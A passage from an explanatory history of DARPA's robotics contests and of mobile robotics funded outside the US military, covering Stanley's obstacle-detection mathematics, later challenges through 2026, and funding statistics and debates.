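DARPA did not add up what the teams spent, but the value of their labour can be roughly estimated. If each of the 1,000 people gave 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work, and an hour was worth $40, their time was worth $10 million. That matches DARPA's whole outlay, before counting vehicles, lasers and computers. The real value was probably higher, because many teams worked for more than a year.

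The prize was not especially lucrative even for the winners. Stanford's team formed in July 2004 and had about 50 members, so an equal share would have been $40,000 each for up to 15 months of work. Volkswagen supplied engineers and Intel supplied the computers. The team's other main supporters were the investment firm Mohr Davidow Ventures, Android, then a small software company, and the drinks maker Red Bull. General Motors was a key sponsor of the Red Team. DARPA's prize mattered mostly because it attracted this other support.

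The teams could not use federal funds, but they still drew on earlier federal research. Stanley's programs exchanged data through a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford's rival in the contest. Stanford's method of learning from a human driver followed the example of ALVINN, the Navlab program from DARPA's Strategic Computing years.

### How Stanley's software found obstacles

Stanley carried five laser range finders on its roof, each tilted down at a different angle. Each laser swept a line across the ground ahead 75 times a second, taking 181 distance readings half a degree apart on each sweep. As the car moved forward, the lines moved with it, and the software combined the readings into a cloud of points. To place each point, the software needed the laser's position and orientation at the moment of the reading.

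The software divided the ground into a grid and labelled each cell as an obstacle, drivable or unknown. A cell held an obstacle if it had two nearby points that differed in height by more than a critical amount, such as 15 centimetres. A cell with readings but no such pair was drivable, and a cell without readings was unknown.

On a moving car this simple test failed badly. The lasers pointed at ground up to 30 metres ahead, and the software's estimate of the car's tilt was never perfect. An error of half a degree at 30 metres shifts a point up or down by

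30 × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.26 metres

which is well over the limit of 15 centimetres. If the front of the car dips on a bump, a laser may scan the same patch of flat road twice with different tilt errors, and the two sets of points lie at different heights. The software then finds a step where there is none. When the team tried the simple test on ground it knew to be drivable, the software marked 12.6 per cent of it as obstacle. Equipment accurate enough to prevent this cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

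The team then plotted the false height differences against the time between the two readings and found that the errors grew as the gap lengthened. Two readings taken almost together have nearly the same tilt error, which cancels out when the software subtracts one height from the other, but over a longer gap the error has time to drift.

The improved test allows for this drift. It treats the height difference between two points as uncertain, with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around the measured value. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, grows in proportion to the time between the readings. The software marks an obstacle only if

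P(height difference > critical height) > required confidence

Suppose the measured height difference between successive scans has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the critical height is 15 centimetres and the required confidence is 95 per cent. If two readings from successive scans differ by 25 centimetres, the difference is five standard deviations above the critical height, so the software marks an obstacle. If the same two heights come from readings 25 scans apart, or a third of a second, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √25, to 10 centimetres, and the difference is only one standard deviation above the critical height. The probability that the step really exceeds 15 centimetres is then about 84 per cent, which is below the required 95, so the software leaves the cell unmarked.

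Comparing each new reading with every earlier one would have taken too much time and memory. Each reading limits how low or high later readings can be without indicating an obstacle. Only the tightest limits matter, so the software kept only two readings for each cell.

The team still had to choose the critical height, the required confidence and the rate of drift, and it set them using data from a human driver. The driver kept to clear ground, and the software labelled every cell the car passed over as drivable and a strip on either side of the road as obstacle. The labels for the strips were often wrong, because much of the desert beside a road is flat, but they took no effort to produce. A program then changed one setting at a time, kept any change that made the map agree better with the labels, and tried smaller changes when the larger ones stopped helping.

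On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacle fell from 12.6 per cent to 0.002 per cent. The team also checked the strips beside the road, because a program could get the same result by hardly ever marking anything. The share marked there barely changed, from 22.6 to 22.0 per cent. Thrun and colleagues give one figure for the drift model and the learned settings together, so their result does not show how much of the improvement came from learning alone.

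The test depended on knowing exactly when each reading was taken. Early in the race, the flow of laser data stalled 17 times, for between 0.3 and 1.1 seconds, and the readings got the wrong times. False obstacles appeared on the map, and Stanley swerved sharply four times, once on an open lake bed with nothing in sight.

Stanley's lasers could find obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for driving at 25 miles an hour, but the team thought it needed 35. To find clear road farther ahead, the software also used a camera. It took a patch of road that the lasers had found clear, learned its colours, and looked for the same colours up to 70 metres away. If it could not find 40 metres of clear road, it slowed the car to 25 miles an hour. The team calculated that without the camera Stanley would have taken about 7 hours and 5 minutes, which might have meant losing the race to Carnegie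 Mellon.

### The Urban Challenge

In the 2005 contest, no vehicle had to cope with another moving vehicle. When Stanley caught up with one of the Carnegie Mellon entries, officials stopped the slower vehicle so that Stanley could drive round it as a stationary obstacle. The next contest, the Urban Challenge of November 2007, put the robots in traffic, along with cars driven by people, on the streets of a closed air force base in Victorville, California.

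The vehicles had six hours to cover about 60 miles while obeying California's traffic laws. They had to wait their turn at junctions, merge, overtake, park and find another way round a blocked road. Besides mapping obstacles, the software now had to pick out other cars, estimate their speed and predict where they would be a few seconds later.

Eleven teams reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe, won $2 million with a time of about 4 hours and 10 minutes. Stanford's Junior came second, about 20 minutes behind, and Virginia Tech's Odin came third. Cornell's and MIT's cars collided at low speed, but both finished.

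DARPA had by now relaxed its rule on federal money and gave 11 of the entrants, including all three eventual prize winners, up to $1 million each to develop their vehicles. The agency thus took on part of the risk that it had left entirely to the teams in 2004.

### From the contests to the car companies

Google started its driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and staffed it largely with people from the contests. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016, and in 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Several of the engineers left to found their own companies.

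| Engineer | Part in the contests | Later work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sebastian Thrun | led Stanford's team | started Google's project |
| Chris Urmson | technical leader of Boss | led Google's project, co-founded Aurora |
| Bryan Salesky | software for Boss | Google, then co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022 |
| Dave Ferguson | route planning for Boss | Google, then co-founded Nuro |
| Anthony Levandowski | riderless motorcycle from Berkeley | Google, then co-founded Otto, which Uber bought |
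| Jesse Levinson | worked on Junior | co-founded Zoox, which Amazon bought |

DARPA listed Levandowski's motorcycle team as withdrawn before the start of the 2004 desert race, and in 2005 the team did not get past the qualifying event. The agency's experts still included self-balancing motorcycles in their list of promising ideas from the first race.

Ten years after the first race, Lieutenant Colonel Scott Wadle of DARPA called the entrants' fresh thinking "the spark that has triggered major advances" in driverless vehicles (DARPA, 2014). The careers in the table partly support his claim. The contests gave these engineers a working vehicle, a deadline and a chance to meet their competitors, and Google could hire many specialists at once.

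But most of them came from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which DARPA had supported since the 1960s and 1980s respectively, rather than from the new circle the agency had hoped to reach. Cars such as Navlab had also steered themselves on roads before the contests, and Volkswagen and General Motors were interested enough to sponsor teams in 2005. The driverless car would very probably have come without the contests, but Google would have found far fewer people ready to build one in 2009.

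### Velodyne's spinning lidar

The most useful piece of hardware came from Digital Auto Drive, which placed twelfth in 2005. The team, which a football-sized rock had stopped in 2004, belonged to David and Bruce Hall, brothers who ran Velodyne, a loudspeaker maker in Morgan Hill, California. They relied on cameras in 2004, but for 2005 they built a rotating lidar with 64 sensors that covered the full circle around the vehicle. The vehicle travelled 26 miles along the course and won no prize. DARPA's report to Congress noted that the lidar was designed to be cheap and fast enough for a moving vehicle, and that the team was looking for military customers.

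Velodyne sold the sensor mainly to the robot teams, and five of the six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge carried one. Google then fitted it to its cars. Part of the sensor's advantage was that it reduced a problem that had troubled Stanley. Stanley's lasers each drew a single line, and the car had to move to fill in the rest, so neighbouring points could come from readings far apart in time. A spinning unit with 64 beams measures a whole patch of ground in a tiny fraction of a second, which leaves little time for tilt errors to drift.

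DARPA created a market for the sensor without paying for its invention. Several well-financed teams needed it at the same time, and neither loudspeaker buyers nor the car industry would have provided that demand in 2005.

### Disaster robots and a shared simulator

DARPA's next big contest began with the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011. Tobe (2015), in *Korean team wins DARPA Robotic Challenge*, wrote that no robots had been immediately available to help. iRobot's PackBots entered the plant only about five weeks after the tsunami, and they could do little more than look round and take measurements. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, which ran from 2012 to 2015, required robots that could do a rescue worker's job in a building made for people.

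At the finals in Pomona, California, in June 2015, 23 teams competed for $3.5 million, according to the Pentagon's *Robots from South Korea, U.S. Win DARPA Finals* (2015), though Tobe counted 24. Each robot had an hour to complete eight tasks, among them driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. It ran on its own batteries, and DARPA deliberately degraded the radio link. An operator could not steer every joint over such a link, so the robot's software had to carry out whole movements by itself.

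Team KAIST from South Korea won with a robot that completed all eight tasks in about 44 minutes. It could kneel and roll on wheels, so it did not have to walk on flat ground, where many of its rivals fell over. A team from Florida came second in about 50 minutes, and Carnegie Mellon came third. The Japanese team Schaft had scored highest in the 2013 trials.

The contest also left behind software that people outside it could use. In 2012 DARPA paid the Open Source Robotics Foundation, a non-profit, to develop Gazebo, a free robot simulator begun at the University of Southern California. Gazebo calculates how a robot's body would move and what its sensors would measure, then sends those measurements to the control program as if they came from a real machine. In 2013 DARPA held a round of the contest entirely in Gazebo and lent several of the best teams Atlas humanoid robots from Boston Dynamics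 to continue with.

Gazebo works closely with ROS, the Robot Operating System, a set of free programs that lets the parts of a robot's software exchange data in a common format. DARPA did not create ROS, which began at Stanford and Willow Garage, a privately financed laboratory in California. But DARPA paid for improvements to Gazebo while Willow Garage was winding down, and a student with no military connection who tests a delivery robot in the simulator today benefits from that work.

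### Robots underground

The Subterranean Challenge, from 2018 to 2021, sent teams of robots into tunnels, underground buildings and caves to find objects and report their positions. DARPA wanted machines for soldiers and civilian rescuers entering damaged underground spaces. Satellite positioning does not work underground, so the robots could not follow a long list of positions as Stanley had. They had to make their own maps and share them over a poor radio connection.

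The first round took place in a mine near Pittsburgh in August 2019. The robots had to deal with mud and water, The Robot Report wrote. Team Explorer, from Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State University, won with large wheeled robots. Its backers included Boeing, Microsoft and FLIR, according to VentureBeat's *Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State team wins first leg of DARPA Subterranean*.

Explorer did not get the prize money, because DARPA was already paying it under contract and reserved the cash in the early rounds for self-funded teams. One of these teams, CTU-CRAS-NORLAB, won $500,000 in the February 2020 second round with 10 points, according to The Robot Report. It had also won $200,000 in the mine. Teams without robots could enter a separate contest held in simulation.

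DARPA cancelled the physical cave round during the pandemic and held the final in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, in September 2021. CERBERUS, an international group of universities, tied on 23 points with a team led by Australia's national science agency. CERBERUS won the $2 million prize because it had reached its score sooner.

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

The most recent of the large robot contests is the DARPA Triage Challenge, in which teams use drones and ground robots to sort injured people from a distance by how urgently they need help. In the 2025 round the teams faced a simulated attack on a transport aircraft and a night ambush. DART, a team entered by the research contractor Battelle, scored 728 points, ahead of the University of Maryland's RoboScout with 630, according to DARPA's *Systems Competition*. Coordinated Robotics came third and won the only cash prize, $300,000,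 as the best team without a DARPA contract.

The final took place at a training site for disaster crews in Texas from 5 to 13 November 2026. DARPA split it into two parts. In the first, the machines worked alone, and each stage measured a single ability. They had 15 minutes to find casualties, with more points for early finds and a penalty for false alarms. Later stages tested how quickly they could assess the injured, identify wounds and measure pulse and breathing. In the second part, medics joined them. Finding casualties and sorting them quickly made up half the score, and the rest depended on how many people the medics treated in time and whether the right casualties left first. Teams earned a bonus if their machines ran without human control for at least 60 per cent of the exercise.

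The final scenario of the DARPA Triage Challenge was a civilian one in which a tornado had just struck an open-air market and left 54 casualties in collapsed buildings, basements and cars. RoboScout won $1.5 million using drones it had built itself and three of Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

RoboScout was one of about a dozen teams with DARPA contracts, which could also compete for cash in the final. Battelle said its contract was worth $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the top prize. For these teams the contest is closer to an ordinary DARPA programme that ends in a public competition. Universities no longer have to risk their own money to take part, but the self-funded outsiders whom the first contests were meant to attract now compete against teams with far more money.

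DARPA ran a more traditional contest in August 2026, the Lift Challenge, for drones that could carry four times their own weight, but no entrant managed it. AVIDrone won $1.25 million with a 29.3-pound (13-kilogram) electric helicopter that lifted 3.84 times its weight and carried the load about five nautical miles (Terrill 2026, *DARPA came close to finding a drone that can lift four times*). Under the all-or-nothing rule of the 2004 contest, it would have won nothing. The agency has also opened a contest for robots that can perform trauma surgery, with $3.5 million in prizes, and expects to use them when casualties outnumber surgeons (DARPA, *Surgical*).

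Other parts of the Pentagon now hold contests too. Of 103 companies that sent proposals to the Army, nine showed humanoid robots or parts for them at a Marine base in Virginia in September 2026, and the Army chose five winners (商傳媒 (2026), in *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索*). A separate Pentagon contest for small drones leads directly to sales, a prospect the entrants of 2004 did not have. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the department plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the manufacturers that did best.

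### Whether the Army got its vehicles

The Army missed Congress's goal. Heidi Shyu, its head of procurement, admitted that it would fall well short of one-third by 2015, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too difficult. Unmanned ground vehicles had been useful for certain jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs, and most of the vehicles used were small and remotely controlled.

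In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems, which was supposed to supply many of the larger robots. Some technology from the desert races did reach military vehicles. By January 2006 Oshkosh had moved parts of TerraMax's system to an Army cargo truck that could carry 16.5 tons and demonstrated the truck to the Army in Arizona. The demonstration did not mean the Army would field a fleet of them.

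In its report on the 2005 race, DARPA claimed that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cover rugged ground at militarily useful speeds and distances. The race showed this only under controlled conditions. DARPA had surveyed the route, supplied a position every 72 metres, and sent a car behind each robot with a switch to stop it. The robots also faced no enemy who could jam satellite signals, dig ditches or shoot. DARPA acknowledged part of the difficulty in the same report, writing that working safely among soldiers and in cities remained a challenge.

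Robot taxis face a similar problem, and their operators solve much of it by mapping each city in detail before offering rides. Operators can choose where and when to drive, while military commanders usually can't. This is probably one reason the technology from the contests reached paying passengers before it reached army convoys.

The Pentagon is still trying to develop driverless vehicles for military use. DARPA has tested four autonomous ground vehicles that together found, tracked and engaged simulated targets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. In August 2026 the department was preparing a joint demonstration of unmanned ground vehicles in North Dakota for that October (Harper 2026, *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo*). In early December the Army was planning to test Arctic supply-hauling robots at a camp in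 Minnesota (Peck 2026, *US Army to test robots for hauling supplies in the Arctic*). DARPA had likewise chosen the desert route of 2005 to represent a supply run.

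## Robotics that grew without United States defence money

The claim that mobile robotics would not exist without defence money has several possible counterexamples in Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and among civilian agencies and companies in the United States. The source of funding is only part of the question, because a robot built with civilian money may still use methods developed under an American defence contract.

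### A neurophysiologist's hobby

The earliest candidate is older than DARPA. In 1948 and 1949 William Grey Walter, a British neurophysiologist, built two small wheeled robots in a back room of his house in Bristol, with help from his wife Vivian, who was also his colleague. He called them tortoises because of their shells. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, traces the project to a theory about the brain. Walter suspected that an animal's behaviour depends more on how its nerve cells are connected than on how many it has. He worked out that 1,000 elements could be connected in about 10^300,000 ways. The number is about right if each element may or may not act on each of the 1,000, itself included, which makes a million possible connections and

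2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030

possible circuits. A model brain with as many cells as a person's was out of the question, so he tried two.

Each tortoise had a light sensor, a touch contact under the shell, and two valves in place of nerve cells. Walter mounted the light sensor on the same shaft as the front wheel, so it always faced the way the wheel pointed. In the dark, the steering motor kept turning the shaft, and the tortoise wandered in loops while the sensor scanned the room. When the sensor picked up a light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove straight at it. A very bright light started the steering again, so the tortoise veered off before reaching it. A knock on the shell closed the contact and made the tortoise steer away from whatever it had hit.

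This is close to the pair of reactions, Cruise and Escape, that are central to the Roomba's program. Holland calls the tortoises the first behaviour-based robots, nearly four decades before Brooks's.

No American money went into Grey Walter's robot tortoises, and probably no British defence money either. Walter made them in his spare time, and his employer, the Burden Neurological Institute, was an independent research unit, according to the Science Museum Group's *Walter, William Grey 1910*. But the war still influenced them. Walter had worked on radar, and he later hired former radar engineers for his institute. He dated the idea to a wartime talk with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wanted help analysing the aiming errors of air gunners. Engineers were then working on target-seeking missiles and on devices that scanned for targets, and Walter combined the two ideas in a toy.

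The tortoises are weaker evidence that a field can grow without United States defence money. Walter later built a circuit that learned to respond to a whistle as if it were a light after 10 to 20 pairings of the two. IEEE Spectrum reports that he then stopped and that nobody else took up the research. *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* attributes this to the primitive electronics of the time and dates the next real progress to the late 1980s, by which time DARPA had been funding robots for twenty years.

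### Hilare in Toulouse

France has a better claim to a continuous line of robotics research. In 1977 Georges Giralt's group at LAAS, a Toulouse laboratory of the national research organisation CNRS, built a mobile robot called Hilare. It weighed 400 kilograms and carried 16 ultrasonic sensors and a laser range finder, according to LAAS's *hilare1's main characteristics*. The same list includes four Intel 80286 processors, which did not exist until 1982, so it must describe the robot after an upgrade. The Musée des arts et métiers' *Hilare autonomous mobile robot* calls Hilare the first French robot able to find its own way through unknown surroundings.

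To do this, Hilare had to build a map as it went, a process Giralt (1990) explained in *Robots et intelligence des machines*. The laser scanned a horizontal slice of the room, and the software turned the measured points into straight lines. The robot then moved and measured again, and the software had to identify which of the new lines were walls already on its map. Giralt thought this was the hardest part. When two lines matched, the software combined their measurements, giving more weight to the more reliable one. In Giralt's example, the robot needed seven steps to get round a crate it had never encountered before.

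The weighting works like this. Suppose the map puts a wall at 3.00 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a new reading puts it at 3.10 metres, with a standard deviation of 5. Each value counts in proportion to one divided by the square of its standard deviation, so the new reading counts four times as much:

(1 × 3.00 + 4 × 3.10) / 5 = 3.08 metres

The result has a standard deviation of about 4.5 centimetres, smaller than that of either measurement, so the robot can build a better map than any single measurement would allow.

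Giralt did not say who paid for Hilare at the start, though CNRS's ordinary budget is the most likely source. Rachid Alami, who joined the laboratory around 1980, said in *Oral-History:Rachid Alami* (Šabanović and Francisco, 2011) that CNRS and the research ministry funded the national robotics programme Giralt launched soon after Hilare began, while companies contributed equipment and practical problems. In one of these problems, two robot arms had to assemble an electrical switch from parts that arrived on a conveyor belt. Another part of the programme dealt with remote-controlled machines for nuclear plants.

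The ideas, however, came largely from California. Giralt wrote that the robots of 1990 were descendants of Shakey, and Laumond, in *Robotique*, describes Giralt's project as taking up a dream that had begun at SRI. Alami visited SRI, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon in the mid-1980s. Laumond adds that SRI's researchers had no application in mind, which must be how Shakey looked from Toulouse, but the contract that paid for it had "reconnaissance" in its title.

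French civilian money supported a line of research that DARPA had started and then dropped. Giralt recalled that interest in mobile robots was at a low point when he began, and by 1990 Hilare was the oldest project of its kind still running. The French case is evidence that the field could have survived without the American military, but it cannot show that the field would have started without it.

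### The driverless vans of Munich

Ernst Dickmanns is the strongest case and also the most awkward, because he worked at the university of the German armed forces in Munich. An aerospace engineer, he set out in 1977 to give vehicles vision, and by 1995 one of his cars had driven itself across Germany.

Dickmanns (2015), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, describes how his research in Germany was funded. Start-up money for a new military university covered a simulator and, in 1984, a five-ton van. The federal research ministry supported the work from 1982 to 1984, and the German Science Foundation, which funds university research, supported it from 1984 to 1991. The car maker Daimler-Benz joined in 1986, in a project for which the research ministry had offered funds. Most of the named grants were civilian, but the German defence ministry was meanwhile paying for related work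 on autonomous driving.

Dickmanns planned around computers that did not yet exist. He expected ordinary market demand to make microprocessors ten times faster every four to five years, and so about a million times faster within two or three decades. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, by contrast, paid for new kinds of computer so that its vehicles could see.

He also chose an easy road. A German motorway has no crossroads, traffic lights or pedestrians, and its designers draw the bends by a rule. The curvature changes at a steady rate along each piece of road, so that at a distance l ahead it is

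C(l) = C₀ + C₁ × l

where C₀ is the curvature at the van and C₁ is the rate of change. On level ground the software needed only these two numbers to describe the shape of the road ahead.

Early processors could not read a whole picture in time, even a small one of 240 by 240 pixels. Dickmanns's first system therefore examined at most six windows of 32 by 32 pixels, about 11 per cent of such a picture. The software used the van's speed and steering and its estimate of the road to calculate where the edge of the lane should appear in the next picture, and searched only there. If the edge appeared a few pixels to one side, the software corrected its estimates of the road's shape and the van's position by a fraction of the error. It then discarded the picture and made the next prediction. At 36 kilometres an hour and ten pictures a second, the van moved one metre between pictures, so the software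 could check the same piece of road 25 times as the van approached it from 30 metres away to 5. According to Dickmanns, nearly everyone else was taking seconds or minutes to process a single picture.

Dickmanns applied a method of prediction and correction from control engineering to images. Rudolf Kalman had published one version of the method in 1960 and David Luenberger another in 1964. Luenberger's appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Military Electronics*. The journal's title indicates that the military was expected to want the result, but it doesn't show who paid for his work.

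| Year | Vehicle | Place | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | Van | Daimler-Benz skidpan, Stuttgart | 36 km/h, slowing for a bend |
| 1987 | Van | Unopened motorway near Dingolfing | 96 km/h, the van's top speed |
| 1988 | Daimler-Benz bus | Test track, Rastatt | Stopped for an obstacle from 40 km/h |
| 1991 | Daimler-Benz van | Fiat test site near Turin | Followed another car at up to 60 km/h |
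| 1994 | Two Mercedes saloons | Motorways near Paris, in traffic | Up to 130 km/h, over 1,000 km in total |
| 1995 | One of the saloons | Munich to Odense, Denmark, and back | Nearly 180 km/h, over 1,600 km without a driver's help |

The drives of 1994 were part of PROMETHEUS, a seven-year programme of European car makers and universities. In the second part of his review, Dickmanns describes a manoeuvre near Paris in which the car requested approval to overtake a bus. The safety driver gave it by switching on the indicator, and the car began to change lanes. The bus then pulled out too, so the car fell in behind it, checked the third lane and overtook there.

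The software drove about 95 per cent of the way to Denmark, and its longest stretch without help was close to 160 kilometres. It usually kept the car within 20 centimetres of its intended line. It could not handle roadworks, because Germany marks temporary lanes in yellow and the cameras recorded only in black and white.

In 2004, the best vehicle in DARPA's first desert race got stuck after 7.4 miles. The German car's 1995 drive shows that fast autonomous driving on good roads existed before the contests, though the comparison is a little unfair to the Americans, since the German car had painted lines to follow and a person at the wheel who could take over. A Carnegie Mellon team also drove across America in the summer of 1995, with software steering over long stretches.

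Dickmanns insists that the German and American groups started their projects without knowing of each other. DARPA kept its vehicle secret, his 1980 plan was an internal report, and the two groups first learned of each other in 1984, at a NATO workshop in Sicily. He is telling the story of his own success, but the dates support his account. His plan came before DARPA's vehicle programme, and he published results on balancing a rod by computer vision in 1982.

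The two projects affected each other afterwards. The companies in PROMETHEUS had planned to guide cars by cables buried in each lane. Dickmanns objected that this would restrict cars to fixed routes, like trains, and wanted to use cameras instead. The other participants were persuaded only after seeing both his 1987 results and DARPA's effort. The German army also gave help that does not appear in any research budget. In 1992 the van became, by his account, the first vehicle allowed to drive itself in ordinary public traffic. It had military number plates, so it needed no civilian permit, and the officer responsible for licensing had watched the tests for six years before he agreed.

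The vans therefore show that driverless cars did not need American defence money. They still had military ties, since an army owned the university, licensed the van and paid for some of the research.

### Walking robots in Japan

Japan concentrated more than other countries on robots that walk like people. Waseda University in Tokyo had a walking humanoid in the early 1970s. Laumond records that Honda's robot P1 took its first steps in 1993, after seven years of secret research. In 1990, about four years into Honda's project, Giralt wrote that copying people tempted everybody but didn't work, and that machines were still a long way from walking on two legs.

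Honda almost certainly paid for this itself, because it needed no partner and kept the project secret. The evidence for Waseda is indirect. *Contemporary research trends in response robotics* (Dadvar and Habibian, 2021) lists the main funders of robotics at 15 universities, eight of them Japanese. The Japanese funders it lists are the education ministry, its science-promotion society and their joint grant scheme. Japanese universities have also largely avoided military research since the Second World War. However, most of the papers surveyed are much more recent than Waseda's first robots, so they are weak evidence of who paid in the 1970s.

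The main method for keeping such robots upright did not come from an American defence contract either. Miomir Vukobratović, an engineer in Belgrade, worked it out around 1970. A robot that stands still will not fall as long as its centre of mass is above its feet. When it speeds up, the point that must stay over the foot moves backwards by

(height of the centre of mass × acceleration) / gravity

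If a robot's centre of mass is one metre up and it accelerates forward at one metre per second squared, its foot must reach a point about 10 centimetres behind its centre of mass, or it tips over backwards. Honda's engineers planned each step to keep this point under the sole.

Walking humanoids are probably the clearest example of a branch of mobile robotics that grew up without Pentagon funding. Giralt admired Raibert's hopping machines in the United States, but noted that they stayed up for only a few seconds. By the time of DARPA's disaster contest, Japan and South Korea had advanced so far with humanoids that a Japanese team led the trials and a Korean team won the final.

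### Mars, warehouses and lawns

NASA wanted autonomous rovers because a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. James Adams had studied the problem of radio delay with the Stanford Cart. NASA worked on a Mars rover in the 1970s, but it never flew. The agency's small rover Sojourner reached Mars in July 1997, and Spirit and Opportunity followed in 2004.

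Congress paid for the rovers through a civilian agency, but some of their methods and engineers came from laboratories that had long worked for DARPA. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the rovers, was also leading DARPA's Urbie project within a year or so of Sojourner's landing. Spirit and Opportunity later received a route planner from Carnegie Mellon called Field D*, a descendant of A*. Dave Ferguson, one of its two inventors, later joined the Boss team.

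Commercial robots often avoid the hard problem of navigating unprepared surroundings. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-robot company that Amazon bought in 2012, stuck coded markers on the warehouse floor, which its robots read to work out their position. The Swedish firm Husqvarna has sold robot mowers since 1995, when it belonged to Electrolux, the maker of the Trilobite vacuum cleaner. Robot mowers traditionally stay on the lawn by detecting a wire round its edge, and wander at random inside it.

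Neither Kiva's robots nor wire-guided mowers needed the navigation research that DARPA paid for, because customers could change the surroundings to suit the robot. An army can't prepare a town this way before entering it. This difference probably explains much of why defence and civilian funders supported different work. Even so, Kiva's robots planned their routes with A*, and newer mowers without a boundary wire often rely on satellite positioning, which began as a Pentagon system.

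### How much of the research the military pays for

These cases show that civilian robotics was possible, but not how large the military's share was. For a partial count, Dadvar and Habibian searched a large index of scientific papers from 1991 to 2020 and identified the 15 institutions most active in response robotics (robots for disasters and emergencies). They then ranked the agencies that had funded those institutions' research across all of robotics by how often other researchers cited that research.

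| Funder | Type | Robotics papers | Citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Science Foundation, US | civilian | 475 | 8,233 |
| Society for the Promotion of Science, Japan | civilian | 696 | 3,304 |
| Education ministry, Japan | civilian | 552 | 3,050 |
| Australian Research Council | civilian | 98 | 2,317 |
| Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, Canada | civilian | 163 | 1,578 |
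| DARPA, US | military | 75 | 1,470 |
| Office of Naval Research, US | military | 112 | 1,352 |
| Kakenhi grants, Japan | civilian | 398 | 1,254 |
| Army Research Laboratory, US | military | 44 | 1,098 |
| National Natural Science Foundation, China | civilian | 183 | 937 |

The three military agencies funded 231 papers, about 8 per cent of the total. Of the work supported by the four American funders, they account for 33 per cent of the papers and 32 per cent of the citations. The National Science Foundation funded twice as many papers as the three agencies combined.

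These figures probably understate the military's part. Only two of the 15 institutions, Carnegie Mellon and Texas A&M, are American, and MIT and Stanford are missing. The ranking leaves out agencies below the top ten, including the Air Force's research office. The index did not record funders systematically until 2008, so it largely misses the years when DARPA was paying for Navlab and the first PackBots. Papers count equally whether the grant behind them was $50,000 or $5 million. However, a paper with two sponsors may count twice, so any share is approximate.

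Measured by money, the figure is higher for at least one university. Widder and colleagues report from Carnegie Mellon's 2023 accounts that the university received 42 per cent of its research funding from the Pentagon. Only two universities received more Pentagon money. The percentage covers the whole university, including semi-autonomous units that do restricted military work, so it does not show how much of the robotics research the Pentagon paid for. Carnegie Mellon is also one of DARPA's oldest partners in robotics, so its percentage is probably well above the figure for American universities generally.

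The federal budget provides a third measure. In 2022 the Pentagon received 41.2 per cent of all federal research and development money, but spent less than a tenth of it on basic and applied research. That spending was therefore at most about 4 per cent of federal research and development. The share has not grown since. According to the Pentagon's accounts, basic and applied research made up 6.2 per cent of its research and development spending in 2025 and 6.6 per cent of its annual appropriations for 2026.

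Federal accounts divide the money by agency and stage of work but give no total for robotics research, and nobody appears to have published one for 2025 or 2026. The available figures suggest that the military has recently paid for about a third of academic robotics in the United States, with a wide margin of error, and for much less in Japan. There is no comparable count for the 1960s and 1970s, but the military's share in the United States must have been far higher then, since DARPA paid for Shakey and largely equipped Stanford's laboratory.

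### Whether the money bent the field

The defence share of robotics funding does not show whether roboticists would have worked on something else without it. Historians of physics have debated the same question. Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military money had turned American physics after the Second World War towards devices and techniques useful to the armed forces and away from fundamental understanding, while physicists kept a comforting belief in their own independence. Daniel Kevles replied in 1990 that calling this a distortion assumes physics had a natural course to leave. He thought it had none, because the society that supports physics always shapes it.

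Military money favoured problems such as driving fast over rough ground. The Grand Challenge moved researchers from understanding difficult terrain to driving quickly across it, which is almost exactly the change Forman described. But DARPA had been the main American sponsor of research on driving over difficult terrain since the 1980s, through the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The slow, careful research that the contest displaced was partly a product of earlier military money, which is Kevles's point.

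Rescue robots are a reasonable example of neglect in the United States. Dadvar and Habibian found 272 papers on response robotics from Japan and 167 from the United States, although the United States published far more robotics papers overall. These were about 1.1 per cent of Japanese robotics papers and 0.5 per cent of American ones. DARPA held a major contest on disaster work only after Fukushima. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the search used phrases such as "rescue robot" and "field robot" and would have missed many papers on bomb disposal machines that could do similar work.

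National needs shaped Japan's figure as well as America's. Dadvar and Habibian trace much of the Japanese interest to the Kobe earthquake, which killed more than 6,000 people in 1995. Japan, with its earthquakes and civilian science ministries, studied collapsed buildings, while the United States, at war in Iraq, bought robots to deal with roadside bombs. Kevles's objection holds here, since neither country shows what roboticists would do if nobody's needs influenced them. But it doesn't refute Forman's evidence, because a historian can compare the two funders without imagining a field free of such influence.

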